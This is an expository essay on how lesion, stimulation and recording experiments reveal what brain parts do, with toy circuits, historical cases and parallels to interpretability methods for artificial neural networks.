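# Finding what a system's parts do by lesioning, stimulating and recording

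## What each method asks about a part

Lesioning, stimulation and recording are the three main ways researchers find out what a part of a brain does. In a lesion study, they look for what an animal or a patient can no longer do after losing a piece of brain tissue. In a stimulation study, they apply a stimulus, classically electric current, to a piece of the brain and watch for an effect. In a recording study, they leave the tissue as it is and measure its activity while the animal does something. Lesions and stimulation came first. Paul Broca, a Paris surgeon, linked articulate speech to a region of the left frontal lobe in 1861, after an autopsy on a patient who had lost the ability to speak. In 1870, Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig made dogs' muscles contract by applying a mild current to the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Recording from single brain cells became possible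 only with twentieth-century amplifiers.

People who study artificial neural networks, the programs behind current language models, use close counterparts of lesioning, stimulating and recording. They overwrite a part's activity with a value meant to carry no information about the input (ablation), put chosen activity into a part (activation patching and steering), and train small classifiers to read properties off a part's activity (probing). These methods are much easier to use on a network than on a brain, because a researcher can read every number in the network exactly, change any of them, and rerun the same input as often as she likes. It is less clear that the results are any easier to interpret.

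### Operations and tasks

*The Epistemology of Evidence in Cognitive Neuroscience*, by the philosopher William Bechtel, describes a mechanism as a system of parts that each perform an operation, with the operations coordinated to produce the activity of the whole. On this account, understanding a mechanism means decomposing it both structurally, into parts, and functionally, into operations. Bechtel uses the term "localization" for linking an operation to the part that performs it. In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson treat both decomposition and localization as heuristics, useful rules of thumb that can mislead a researcher.

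Researchers hope to localize an operation, which is a step that a part contributes, rather than the whole task that the person or animal performs. Reading a word aloud, for example, is a task. In the neurologist Norman Geschwind's model of it, visual areas at the back of the brain process the letters, an area in the temporal lobe handles comprehension, Broca's area plans the speech, and the neighbouring motor areas direct the mouth. No single area in the model performs the whole task. The neuroimaging researchers Petersen and Fiez, whom Bechtel quotes, made the same point about sport when they said that there is no "tennis forehand area" to discover. Later work has repeatedly challenged the particular assignments in Geschwind's model, as Bechtel notes, but the form of the explanation has survived.

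Early localizers assigned whole tasks to areas. Around 1800 Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, gave each mental faculty its own organ in the brain and looked for bumps on the skull above it. Broca had far better evidence, but he too placed a whole task, articulate speech, in the frontal lobe. Bechtel (2002), in *Aligning Multiple Research Techniques in Cognitive Neuroscience*, points out that Broca's data showed that speech depended on the area, but not which of the operations in speech took place there. He still considers such claims useful, because localizing a task in one place gives later researchers something to correct. When they find other areas that the task also needs, they can start to split it up.

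If removing a part stops a system from doing a task, that part didn't necessarily perform the task. *Studying the brain 1. Lesion and stimulation studies*, a set of UC San Diego lecture slides, asks students to imagine taking something out from under a car's hood and finding that the car can no longer go backwards. They may have removed a "reverse engine", a connection between that engine and the wheels, or the controls that switch it on. More likely, the car has no reverse engine. It has one engine that supplies the torque to move it in either direction, and no separate part for going backwards.

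The list of tasks does not supply the candidate operations, so researchers have to propose them first, by working out what a task requires given the information available. Experiments then provide evidence for or against the proposal. In much of biology, a researcher can follow a material as it changes and see one intermediate product after another. *Mechanisms in Cognitive Psychology* (2022) contrasts this with operations that transform information, which are harder to identify because behaviour gives little guidance about them. Nobody knows the parts of a brain the way an engineer repairing a radio knows its components, which other engineers chose for what they can do.

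### Neurons and transformers

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own along a fibre as spikes (or action potentials), which are brief electrical pulses. In the 1920s Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman cut away a muscle until a single sense organ remained connected to its nerve fibre, and found that every spike on that fibre had the same size. Hanging a heavier weight on the muscle made the spikes more frequent but not larger, and the firing was fastest just after a new weight was added. So researchers usually describe a neuron's activity by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. To detect spikes, they place an electrode, a fine conductor, inside the neuron or next to it. An electrode can also stimulate the tissue by delivering a pulse of current.

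An artificial neural network computes an output from an input in a series of steps called layers, each of which takes in numbers and produces new ones. The numbers that a part of the network produces on a given input are its activations. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintain a long list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from its attention heads, which move information between tokens. An attention head assigns a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, gathers information from their streams in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The rest of the layer is a block of artificial neurons that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final stream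 into probabilities for the next token.

A researcher can treat a single attention head, a single artificial neuron or a direction as a part. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across the numbers in a stream. In a stream with only two numbers, the amount of the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 in the activation (3, 4) and 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 in the activation (4, −3). Real streams have thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Directions matter because a network may represent a property by a pattern over many numbers, none of which means much by itself. Neuroscientists have a similar worry about single neurons, and Bechtel mentions that a psychological function may correspond to a pattern spread over many cells.

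### What each experiment can show at most

Bechtel (2002) argues that when a system's parts work closely together, researchers cannot observe directly what each part does, because the parts' activities are too well coordinated to stand out individually. Researchers must instead inhibit a part, excite it, or correlate its activity with the tasks it might be involved in. These approaches correspond to lesions, stimulation and recording. Other divisions exist, such as the interference, activation and additive strategies in Craver's *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory* (2002).

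A lesion can show at most that the task depended on the part in the system tested. Bechtel's example is the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the cortex. An animal without it cannot see, but this doesn't show that the nucleus does the seeing or what its cells contribute. The result is also limited to the system tested because other areas adapt after an injury. The researcher is testing a brain that has rearranged itself around the damage, and it may not behave like the original brain minus one part. Adaptation can also hide a part's contribution, since an animal that performs normally after a lesion may have used the part for the task before.

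Stimulation can show that activity in a part is able to produce an effect. If a region is responsible for some activity, stimulating the region should change that activity, usually by increasing it. The converse does not hold, according to slides from UC San Diego, because a region can produce an effect under stimulation without being responsible for it in ordinary life. Producing an effect also doesn't show that the part is sufficient by itself. When Fritsch and Hitzig's current moved a dog's leg, the movement also depended on the spinal cord, nerves and muscles. Current can also spread beyond the intended target, so it may be unclear what was stimulated.

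Recording shows that a part's activity varies with something, such as a stimulus, a movement, or a period in which the animal has to remember. It is natural to say that the part carries information about that thing. Bechtel treats the claim that the part processes this information as a separate inference, since the part might only pass it along. Comparing neighbouring areas can help. Suppose that cells in one visual area respond to illusory contours, edges that people see where the image has none, and that cells in the area feeding it do not. Then the contour is probably computed between the two. But it could instead be computed in later areas that send signals back to the recorded cells. Researchers also learn only about the stimuli they thought to try.

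Lesioning a part gives evidence about whether a task needs it, while recording from the part shows what it responds to. Neither method can therefore replace the other, since even a highly selective cell may be one the animal can do without. *Discovering and Modeling Mechanisms*, an introductory set of slides from UC San Diego, concludes that no strategy is foolproof and that combining several gives the best results. How much combining them helps is easiest to see in a system where we already know the right answer.

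### A circuit with five parts

The following circuit is invented. Its input x is 0 or 1, and it has five parts.

- A copies x.
- B copies x only when A is missing. Otherwise B stays at 0.
- C copies x, but nothing reads C.
- P is a supply that always has the value 1.
- D does nothing and stays at 0.

The output is 1 when P is 1 and at least one of A and B is 1, or in symbols

output = P × max(A, B).

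With all five parts in place, the output equals x. When x = 1, A and P are both 1, so the output is 1. When x = 0, A and B are both 0, so the output is 0. We call an output of 1 the response.

An experimenter who cannot see the wiring can set x and watch the output. She can also do three things to any part: record its value at x = 0 and at x = 1, remove it (set its value to 0 permanently), or drive it (force its value to 1) while x is 0. This gives fifteen results.

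| Part | Does its activity vary with x? | Does removing it alone abolish the response? | Does driving it at x = 0 produce a response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | no | yes |
| C | yes | no | no |
| P | no | yes | no |
| D | no | no | no |

Most of the entries follow from the definitions, but A and P need explaining. Removing A doesn't change the output because B starts copying x as soon as A is missing. Driving P has no effect because P is already at 1, and when x = 0 there is no signal in A or B for it to act on.

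An experimenter who only removed parts would misjudge this circuit. She would find that only the loss of P matters, although P carries no information about x. She would also put A, which carries the signal on every trial of the intact circuit, in the same class as D, which does nothing.

Two methods distinguish more parts than one, but any two still leave some parts looking alike. If she records and removes, A and C give identical results because both follow x and the circuit still responds without either, yet A produces the output and C has no connection to it. B and D also look the same, since both are silent and dispensable. If she records and drives, she can tell A, B and C apart, but P and D both give "no, no", even though D does nothing and the circuit never responds without P. If she removes and drives, she can identify P, but she can't tell A from B or C from D.

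With all three methods combined, the five rows are different, so each part has its own pattern of results. But this example is close to the most favourable case possible, because each lesion removes exactly one part, each stimulation reaches exactly one part, and every result is a clear yes or no.

### What the table leaves out

Different rows in the table do not yet explain how the circuit works. Consider a second circuit with the same five parts and one change. When A is missing, B now stays at 0 and C takes over instead. The output does not depend on C while A is present, but follows C once A is gone. The experimenter repeats her fifteen tests and gets exactly the same table. A still varies with x, removing it is still harmless (now because of C), and driving it still works. B is silent, removing it is harmless, and driving it produces a response. C follows x, removing it while A is present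 is harmless, and driving it does nothing. The results for P and D are unchanged.

So she cannot learn from the table that B is A's reserve. To find that out, she has to remove two parts together. In the original circuit, removing A and B leaves the output at 0 whatever x is, while removing A and C makes no difference. In the second circuit, the results are reversed. Recording from B after removing A could give her a hint, since B would then begin to follow x. But C follows x as well, so she needs the double removal to find out which of them the response now depends on.

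Five parts give only ten pairs to try, but a hundred parts give 4,950. If a function has two reserves, the experimenter needs to try triples, and a hundred parts give 161,700 of those. In practice she will need some idea of where the reserves might be before she starts.

B also raises a difficulty about the notion of an operation. It does nothing in the intact circuit and copies x in the damaged one, so what it does depends on the state of another part. The search for localized operations usually assumes that such dependence is mild. Bechtel, in *Referring to localized cognitive operations in parts of dynamically active brains*, traces the assumption to Herbert Simon's idea of a nearly decomposable system, whose parts behave almost independently in the short run and influence each other only in an aggregate way over longer periods. Simon's example was a building with well-insulated rooms,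 where each room quickly settles at its own temperature and the building as a whole evens out slowly.

Bechtel thinks brains fit this picture poorly. The visual system has as many connections running backwards through its supposed stages as forwards, and even more running sideways. Critics who approach the brain as a dynamical system go further, claiming that every component contributes to every behaviour of the whole, which would leave nothing to localize. They point to the persistent variability in lesion and imaging data, which most researchers treat as noise. Their claim can only be an empirical one about brains, since it isn't true of every system (C and D contribute nothing to the output of the first circuit). Bechtel still supports localization but rejects the idea that a part performs the same operation regardless of its surroundings. He says a part's operation can vary substantially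 with its interactions with other parts, and B is an extreme example. A researcher who accepts this should report both what a part does and the conditions under which it does it.

The row for A also doesn't settle which operation A performs. The experimenter knows that A is 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0. A part that copies its input would give this result, and so would a part that compares its input with a threshold of one half. Recording, removing and driving parts cannot separate these two operations as long as x takes only the values 0 and 1, so she would have to try another value, such as x = 0.7.

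P is harder to interpret, because its activity never changes. The results "no, yes, no" would fit a power supply, a constant that the output stage needs to reach its threshold, a signal that the animal is awake, or an instruction to respond that the experimenter gave at the start and never withdrew. She can test some of these. If she removes P and records from A, she will find that A still copies x, so P does not power A and must act somewhere between A and the output. To learn more, she would have to change something other than x, for instance by letting the animal fall asleep or withdrawing the instruction, and she will only think of doing so if she already suspects that sleep or the instruction matters.

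## Lesions in brains

When Paul Broca met his patient Leborgne in April 1861, Leborgne had lived in hospital for twenty years. He had first lost the ability to speak, though he could still make sounds and say a few words, including "Tan", which became his nickname. Later he lost feeling on the right side of his body and became paralysed. He came to Broca because of gangrene in the paralysed leg.

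Paris physicians were arguing at the time about whether speech had its own place in the brain. Bechtel recounts that Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, the Dean of the Faculty of Medicine, had assigned speech to the frontal lobes on evidence from a number of patients. His opponents pointed to people with frontal damage who spoke normally, and to others with intact frontal lobes who had lost their speech. Broca was drawn to Bouillaud's view and proposed to treat Leborgne as a test of it. Leborgne died a week later. At the autopsy Broca found a massive lesion centred on the third fold of the left frontal lobe, and he concluded that articulate speech was located in this fold.

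### From the lesion to the claim

Broca first had to work out which damage had caused which symptom. The lesion he saw in 1861 was in the brain of Leborgne, who had been mute for years before he also became numb and paralysed. Broca argued that the damage had probably begun at the centre of the lesion and spread outwards, so the centre accounted for the earliest symptom. This was reasonable, but he couldn't check it because nobody could look inside a living brain.

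To generalize from one patient, he collected more cases. He also narrowed his claim, saying that the control of speech typically lies on the left. Exceptions kept turning up. Some people spoke normally although the fold was destroyed, which is evidence that speech does not need the fold, at least in them. Others could not speak although the fold was intact. These cases count less against his claim because they show only that speech needs other things too, as we would expect if it is made up of several operations in different places. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage in the temporal lobe whose main trouble seemed to be understanding language.

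The last inference, from "speech failed without this fold" to what the fold does, is the hardest. The psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated the problem with a radio, an example Bechtel repeats. If someone removes a transistor and the radio starts to hum, it would be a mistake to call the transistor a hum suppressor. The remaining parts produce the hum when they run without it. Similarly, the rest of the brain produces a patient's symptoms.

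### Single and double dissociations

Comparing two tasks can narrow down the possibilities. A lesion that impairs task A and spares task B produces a single dissociation. This can happen even if both tasks use the damaged part, because A may be more demanding. Suppose that A needs 80% of the part's cells to be working and B needs 40%. A lesion that kills half the cells will abolish A and spare B, and a lesion that kills 70% will abolish both.

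In a double dissociation, damage to one part of the brain impairs task A but not task B, while damage to another part impairs B but not A. A difference in difficulty alone can't explain this pattern. Neuropsychologists have therefore often taken double dissociations as compelling evidence that the brain performs the two tasks separately.

They are weaker evidence than that, as a small invented system shows. It has two parts, whose outputs u and v are both 1 when the parts are healthy and 0 after a lesion. Both tasks draw on both parts:

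strength of A = 0.7u + 0.3v

strength of B = 0.3u + 0.7v

The system performs a task when its strength on that task is at least 0.5. In the healthy system, its strength is 1 on both tasks, A and B. Without the first part, A drops to 0.3 and fails, while B drops to 0.7 and still succeeds. Without the second part, the results are reversed. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though both parts contribute to both tasks. The parts differ only in how much they contribute to each task, and the threshold turns that difference into success or failure.

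Trained networks behave like this too. Bechtel cites work by Hinton and Shallice (1991), among others, in which different kinds of damage to a single artificial network produced double dissociations, although the network was known to have no separate subsystems for the two tasks. David Plaut's *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995) examined a network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the "clean-up" connections, which turned a rough first guess at a meaning into an exact one, impaired concrete words more. Every word used both sets of connections, but concrete words had richer meanings in this network, so the clean-up connections could correct a poor first guess at them more easily. Concrete words were therefore affected more when those connections were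 lost. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place could have quite different effects, which is a problem for inferences from a single patient.

In *On Imputing Function to Structure from the Behavioural Effects of Brain Lesions* (2000), Young, Hilgetag and Scannell simulated lesions in a model of the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and looked at how activity fell elsewhere in the model. When they applied the usual rules of inference to the results, every rule, including double dissociation, readily led them to assign functions to the wrong structures. In a much smaller network for turning towards a stimulus, they could recover the role of each structure from the effects of lesions, but only if they knew how the network was connected and defined "function" exactly.

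### Ways of removing a part

Patients like Leborgne have other drawbacks as evidence. Stroke damage follows the blood vessels, so it affects some regions often and others hardly ever, and it almost never stops at the border between two areas. Researchers usually see the patient days to years after the injury. In animals, they can choose the place, the time and one of several methods. The following table draws on two reviews, *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) and *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022).

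| Method | How it works | How long it lasts | Does it spare passing fibres? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suction | A surgeon removes the tissue by eye | Permanent | No |
| Nerve-cell toxin | An injected toxin overstimulates cells until they die | Permanent | Yes |
| Cooling | A cold loop on the surface reduces firing | Minutes to hours | No |
| Muscimol | An injected drug inhibits cells | Usually hours | Yes |
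| Light (optogenetics) | Light acts on proteins that a virus or genetic engineering has put into the cells | Milliseconds to hours | Yes |

Passing fibres run through or near the target but belong to cells elsewhere. Removing tissue by suction also cuts these fibres, whereas a toxin that kills cells by overexciting them leaves the fibres intact.

Every method trades off silencing the whole target against leaving its neighbours alone. Suction is the only common way to remove a large area almost completely and confirm the removal, but it can't reach many deep structures without damaging what lies above them. Drugs can reach nearly any structure, but it is hard to tell how far they have spread. Light allows the most precise timing, but in a large brain it may reach only some of the cells, so the area is disturbed rather than silenced. Slonina and colleagues point out that any part of the target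 that is spared can be enough to support some of the behaviour, while silencing a neighbouring area inflates the deficit.

### Fibres and neighbours

Research on the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, is the best-known case in which the choice of method changed the conclusion. In a reversal-learning task, a monkey learns which of two objects earns food, and then the experimenter switches the food to the other object. Monkeys do badly at this after a surgeon removes their orbitofrontal cortex by suction. For decades researchers explained the deficit by saying that the area inhibits responses that are no longer rewarded.

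Rudebeck and his colleagues made the lesion with a toxin instead, and the monkeys were unimpaired at reversal learning. They also reacted normally to a fake snake, unlike monkeys with suction lesions. But after eating their fill of one food, they did not shift their choices away from it, whereas healthy monkeys do. So the area seems to help update the value of things, but on this evidence it does not inhibit old responses. The toxin and suction lesions had the same intended boundaries and were of similar size, and the tasks were virtually identical. However, the suction group had only three monkeys, all from earlier studies, and was compared with its own ten controls.

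Rudebeck's team tested whether damage to passing fibres, rather than to orbitofrontal cells, caused the deficits. They used suction to remove only a small part of the area, at a place chosen to cut the fibres. According to Bell and Bultitude, these monkeys had deficits similar to those of monkeys that had lost the whole area.

It is less clear which fibres matter. *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage* (Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues, 2024) examined fibres that carry the transmitter acetylcholine to the anterior cingulate cortex, an area on the inner face of each hemisphere. The team removed the orbitofrontal cortex by suction on one side in three monkeys, leaving the other side for comparison. At least four weeks later, they stained the tissue for an enzyme that marks such fibres. The front part of the cingulate had clearly less of the enzyme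 on the damaged side. There was no significant difference in the rear part or in the striatum, which gets most of its acetylcholine from local cells. Damage to the cingulate itself also impairs reversal learning, though more mildly, which is consistent with the loss of these fibres contributing to the deficit. But the team did not test behaviour, because lesions on one side rarely have lasting effects on it, and nobody has yet shown in the same animals that losing these fibres causes the deficit.

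The result may also be specific to macaques. Rygula, Walker and colleagues (2010) note in *Differential Contributions of the Primate Ventrolateral Prefrontal and Orbitofrontal Cortex* that toxin lesions do impair reversal learning in marmosets, which are smaller monkeys from South America. The macaque experiments therefore can't rule out that other primates need the area for this task.

Suction can also give misleading results by damaging a neighbouring area. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the inner temporal lobes of a patient, H.M., to relieve his epilepsy, and H.M. could no longer form new memories of events. To find out which structure was responsible, Mortimer Mishkin removed the hippocampus, the amygdala or both from monkeys. Removing either one impaired object recognition only mildly, but removing both impaired it severely, as would be expected if each could compensate for the other.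 Removing both is the right test for such compensation only if nothing else is damaged, and reaching them by suction meant damaging the rhinal cortex next to them. Later experiments showed that lesions of the rhinal cortex alone caused a similar deficit, and that toxin lesions of both the hippocampus and the amygdala caused none when they spared the rhinal cortex.

### Compensation

Monkeys seem to have a backup for moving their eyes. People and monkeys look around with saccades, quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that drive saccades. Stimulating either area with electrical current produces a saccade.

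Bell and Bultitude review the effects of permanently lesioning two brain areas involved in saccades in monkeys. A monkey with a lesion in only one area has trouble with saccades temporarily, but the trouble persists if both areas are lesioned. The two areas seem to belong to independent pathways, each sufficient by itself to produce saccades.

A later experiment contradicted the view that the superior colliculus and the frontal eye field control saccades through independent pathways. Researchers temporarily silenced the superior colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and stimulated the frontal eye field with current. If the pathways were independent, the current should have produced saccades as usual. In about half the cases it produced none, and in the rest the eyes landed in abnormally variable places. Bell and Bultitude conclude that when one area is lost, the other can compensate,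 but only after a delay.

This is probably right, but the two kinds of experiment differ in more than timing. The lesion studies looked at saccades that the monkeys made themselves, whereas the inactivation study looked at saccades that a current evoked. It is also possible that the frontal eye field was able to do its job all along, and that the brainstem could not respond properly because it had suddenly lost its usual input from the colliculus. In that case the delay would be the time the brainstem needed to settle down. (Artificial networks can compensate too, and much faster, as the section on ablation describes.)

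### Off-target effects

There is direct evidence in songbirds that a downstream area can fail in this way. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes the accident in Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard that led to this evidence. The team had trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. When they silenced part of the motor cortex with muscimol, the rats could no longer do this. Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy that region completely with a toxin. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat pressed the lever correctly.

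Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) followed this up in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* by giving five rats muscimol. All five did badly and their paw movements lost their usual form, even in the rat with the weakest dose, whose skill later survived the lesion. The team also stimulated the motor cortex of five other rats with light for 50 milliseconds or one second. This disrupted their presses during the task but produced no visible movement at rest. Yet rats with much larger permanent lesions had performed normally when the laboratory first tested them, five to ten days after surgery.

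Nobody knew which circuits below the cortex controlled this skill, so Otchy and colleagues studied zebra finches, whose song circuits are well mapped. An area called Nif excites another, HVC, which generates the timing of the song. The team destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. When the birds began to sing again two days later, their songs were close to normal. In five other birds, the team silenced Nif with the drug muscimol. These birds typically sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of a young bird, or of an adult without HVC. The same dose injected above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

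To see what happened in between, the team recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on the same side with an electric current. They destroyed more than 80% of Nif in four of eleven birds. HVC's spontaneous activity collapsed at once and recovered over the following hours. The birds sang again after a little over an hour on average, and some of these first songs were badly degraded. The song was back by the second day. By the third, HVC's activity during singing differed from its old pattern by no more than the ordinary drift in such recordings. The more of Nif was destroyed, the more HVC changed, with correlations of about −0.9 on both measures.

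Otchy and colleagues propose that the birds recover because neurons adjust their own excitability. They modelled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons excites the next, with some extra excitation from Nif. When they removed Nif from the model, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, so activity moved along the chain slowly and often died out before the end. When they then let each neuron adapt, for instance by lowering its threshold, the chain recovered. The model therefore predicts that songs will run slow and break off early for a few days, as they did in the lesioned birds.

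A researcher who had only silenced Nif would have concluded that it stores or produces the song. Otchy and colleagues call its role in singing permissive, meaning that the area must be active during the behaviour but supplies no essential information. They call an area instructive if it supplies information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. In the invented five-part circuit, P is permissive and A is instructive. The claim that motor cortex is only permissive in the rats rests on analogy, since the team did not record from the circuits downstream.

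### Brief silencing or recovery?

Researchers disagree about which result to trust when temporary and permanent lesions give conflicting results. Bell and Bultitude think that temporary methods best show what an area contributes, because they give the brain no time to reorganise and the animal no time to find another strategy. Slonina and colleagues add that the connected areas stay healthy between sessions, whereas they may not after a permanent lesion. Destroying the primary auditory cortex, for example, causes degeneration in a part of the thalamus that sends it signals.

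Otchy and colleagues reply that time for compensation matters less if the animal had no chance to relearn, so they chose skills that an animal doesn't practise by accident, as it would walking or seeing. Each rat and bird also had its own way of moving or singing, which came back unchanged. An animal that had relearned the skill with a different circuit would probably have ended up with a somewhat different version. The argument is strongest for the birds with lesions on both sides, which had not sung at all before their songs returned. The four birds with lesions on one side sang during their recovery, so practice could have helped them.

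But a behaviour can return in its old form without the circuit returning to its old state. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, used a virus to permanently stop many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC from signalling. After ten days the finches' songs bore no resemblance to the originals. The old structure began to reappear after 40 to 50 days, and by about day 70 the songs were very similar to the originals. At night, however, HVC was still much less active than in normal birds. These birds kept most of HVC and could practise for weeks, so the experiment doesn't show that another area took over the song. Slonina and colleagues do, however, think it likely that other circuits can sometimes take over even an instructive role.

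A full recovery on one task also does not show how an animal would do on tasks that the researchers did not test. In *A robust role for motor cortex*, Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023) had rats without motor cortex cross an obstacle course. On many measures these rats did as well as intact rats, and they were clearly impaired only when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed under them. So the lever-pressing results show that a rat can perform a practised skill without motor cortex, but it may still need motor cortex for emergencies. It also needs motor cortex to learn the lever task, as the Harvard laboratory had found earlier.

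If an animal quickly recovers a skill after a lesion, without practice, the lost part cannot have been the only place that held the skill. Such a recovery seems more informative than a deficit after brief silencing, which is compatible with the silenced part having almost any role. If the animal never recovers, the result is still ambiguous, because the lesion may have removed an essential part, cut passing fibres, or caused lasting harm downstream.

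Researchers can address this by testing on several time scales, as Otchy and colleagues did when they silenced a part, then destroyed it, and measured behaviour from the first hours onwards. Recording downstream at the same time helps distinguish an off-target effect from the loss of the part's own contribution.

Lesioning several sites can also help. Slonina and colleagues review work on how animals locate sounds, in which researchers silenced the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone, separately and together. Only silencing both reproduced the severe deficit that others had attributed to the primary cortex. Two areas may also depend on each other rather than replace each other. To test for this, researchers can remove area X in the left hemisphere and area Y in the right. The animal can usually still do the task, because the remaining X and Y can communicate across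 the midline. If it fails once researchers cut the connections between the hemispheres, the task needs X and Y to work together.

Researchers can make a second lesion to find out which tissue took over a function lost after the first, but the result may depend on the size of the first lesion. Lopes and colleagues describe how Charles Sherrington and his co-workers removed the whole arm region of motor cortex in apes and monkeys and saw most skilled movements return. Removing the neighbouring cortex and the corresponding area in the other hemisphere did not bring the deficit back, and they never found out where the recovery had taken place. Decades later, Glees and Cole removed only small regions, such as the one for the thumb. After recovery, stimulating the surrounding cortex moved the affected fingers, and removing it brought the weakness back.

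## Electrical stimulation of brains

After Luigi Galvani made a frog's leg contract with electricity, physiologists repeatedly tried to excite the cerebral cortex the same way, with little success. Fritsch and Hitzig succeeded in 1870. According to *A Brief History of Cerebellar Neurostimulation*, they opened a dog's skull and applied brief pulses from a battery through platinum wires. Pulses to different points in the front part of the cortex moved different parts of the body.

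Their conclusion extended beyond muscles to mental functions. In a passage that *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity* quotes, they claimed that some of these functions certainly depend on circumscribed centres in the cortex, and that probably all of them do. Their result also fitted an idea of the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, who had watched epileptic fits begin in one part of the body and spread to neighbouring parts in order, and suspected that uncontrolled excitation in a patch of cortex caused them.

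David Ferrier, a Scottish neurologist, repeated Fritsch and Hitzig's experiments in many species of mammal. He applied the current for longer and saw coordinated movements that looked purposeful, whereas they had seen only twitches (Graziano, Taylor and Moore, 2002, *Complex Movements Evoked by Microstimulation of Precentral Cortex*).

### The dispute of 1881

Friedrich Goltz, a physiologist from Strasbourg, had removed large parts of the cortex from dogs, and the dogs could still walk. Lopes and colleagues describe his debate with Ferrier at a medical congress in London in August 1881. Goltz claimed that no damage to the cortex could completely paralyse a muscle, and that his dogs had mainly lost intelligence. Ferrier warned against generalizing from dogs to monkeys and people. He had paralysed one of a monkey's legs by destroying a small region of motor cortex on the opposite side.

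Goltz and Ferrier each brought an animal. Goltz's dog walked about and avoided obstacles, but it showed no fear when someone cracked a whip, and it ignored tobacco smoke blown in its face. Ferrier's monkey was paralysed on one side, like a stroke patient. The autopsies favoured Ferrier. The monkey's lesion was confined to the motor cortex, while the dog had lost less tissue than expected, especially on the left.

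But Goltz's observation was sound. Charles Sherrington later traced the damaged fibres in Goltz's dogs and found that a dog could run, leap and turn easily after losing nearly all of its corticospinal tract, the bundle of fibres from the cortex to the spinal cord. He noticed only some clumsiness in fine movements. In monkeys and humans, some of these fibres end directly on the neurons that drive the muscles. In cats and rats, they mostly end on intermediate cells, and losing motor cortex impairs movement much less.

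Applying current to the motor cortex moves the limbs in all of these species. Stimulation showed that a dog's motor cortex can move its leg, but it couldn't show that the dog needs its motor cortex to walk.

In 1874 Robert Bartholow applied current to the exposed cortex of a patient with a tumour that had eroded the scalp, and produced movements and sensations on the opposite side of the body. By the early twentieth century, neurosurgeons were using stimulation to find areas they should avoid cutting. *Transcranial brain stimulation* describes the usual procedure, in which surgeons applied alternating current at 50 or 60 Hz to a conscious patient's brain for half a second to several seconds.

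Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, mapped the body onto the cortex by stimulating it electrically during operations on awake patients. The patients could tell him what they felt, so he could map sensations as well as movements. The motor map runs from the feet at the top of the brain to the face near the bottom. In the map that Penfield published with Edwin Boldrey in 1937, the areas for different body parts overlapped, and later researchers also found little order within the large region for the arm and hand. Popular drawings, which show a little man stretched along the cortex, make the map look tidier than it is.

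### What a pulse of current does

A pulse makes a neuron fire if it pushes the voltage across the cell's membrane past a threshold. It does this more easily at the axon, the fibre that carries the neuron's spikes, than at the cell body. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the current also excites axons that only pass through the stimulated area. A spike that starts partway along an axon travels both forwards to the axon's endings, as usual, and backwards to the cell body, which may lie in a different area.

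Researchers often can't tell which route a signal took from the stimulated site to another brain area. In *Connectivity of the Primate Superior Colliculus Mapped by Concurrent Microstimulation*, researchers stimulated the superior colliculus of monkeys while measuring activity elsewhere with fMRI, which detects changes in the blood after neurons become active. They found responses in the frontal eye field and other areas of cortex that send axons to the colliculus. The signal could have run backwards along those axons or forwards through the thalamus.

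A traditional estimate of how far a current reaches says that the current needed to excite a neuron grows with the square of its distance from the electrode:

I = K × r², or r = √(I / K).

Suppose K is 1,000 microamps per square millimetre, a round number chosen for illustration. Then 10 microamps reach 0.1 mm and 100 microamps reach about 0.32 mm, so ten times the current excites a ball of tissue with about 32 times the volume. On this view, a weak current should activate a small, compact group of cells.

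In *Direct activation of sparse, distributed populations of cortical neurons by electrical microstimulation*, Histed, Bonin and Reid (2009) used a microscope and a dye that brightens when a neuron fires to find the active cells. Even weak currents activated a thin scattering of neurons over a wide area, with silent neurons in between, rather than a compact ball. The likely reason is that the current excited axons within a few tens of micrometres of the electrode's tip, and the scattered cells were the ones these axons belonged to. The square law may still be roughly right for pieces of axon, but it can't be used to locate their cell bodies.

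The timing is also unnatural, because each pulse makes all of the axons it excites fire almost at once, even if they belong to cells that respond to different things. In ordinary activity these cells would fire at different moments, and some would stay silent while others fired, so the brain may never produce the electrode's pattern by itself.

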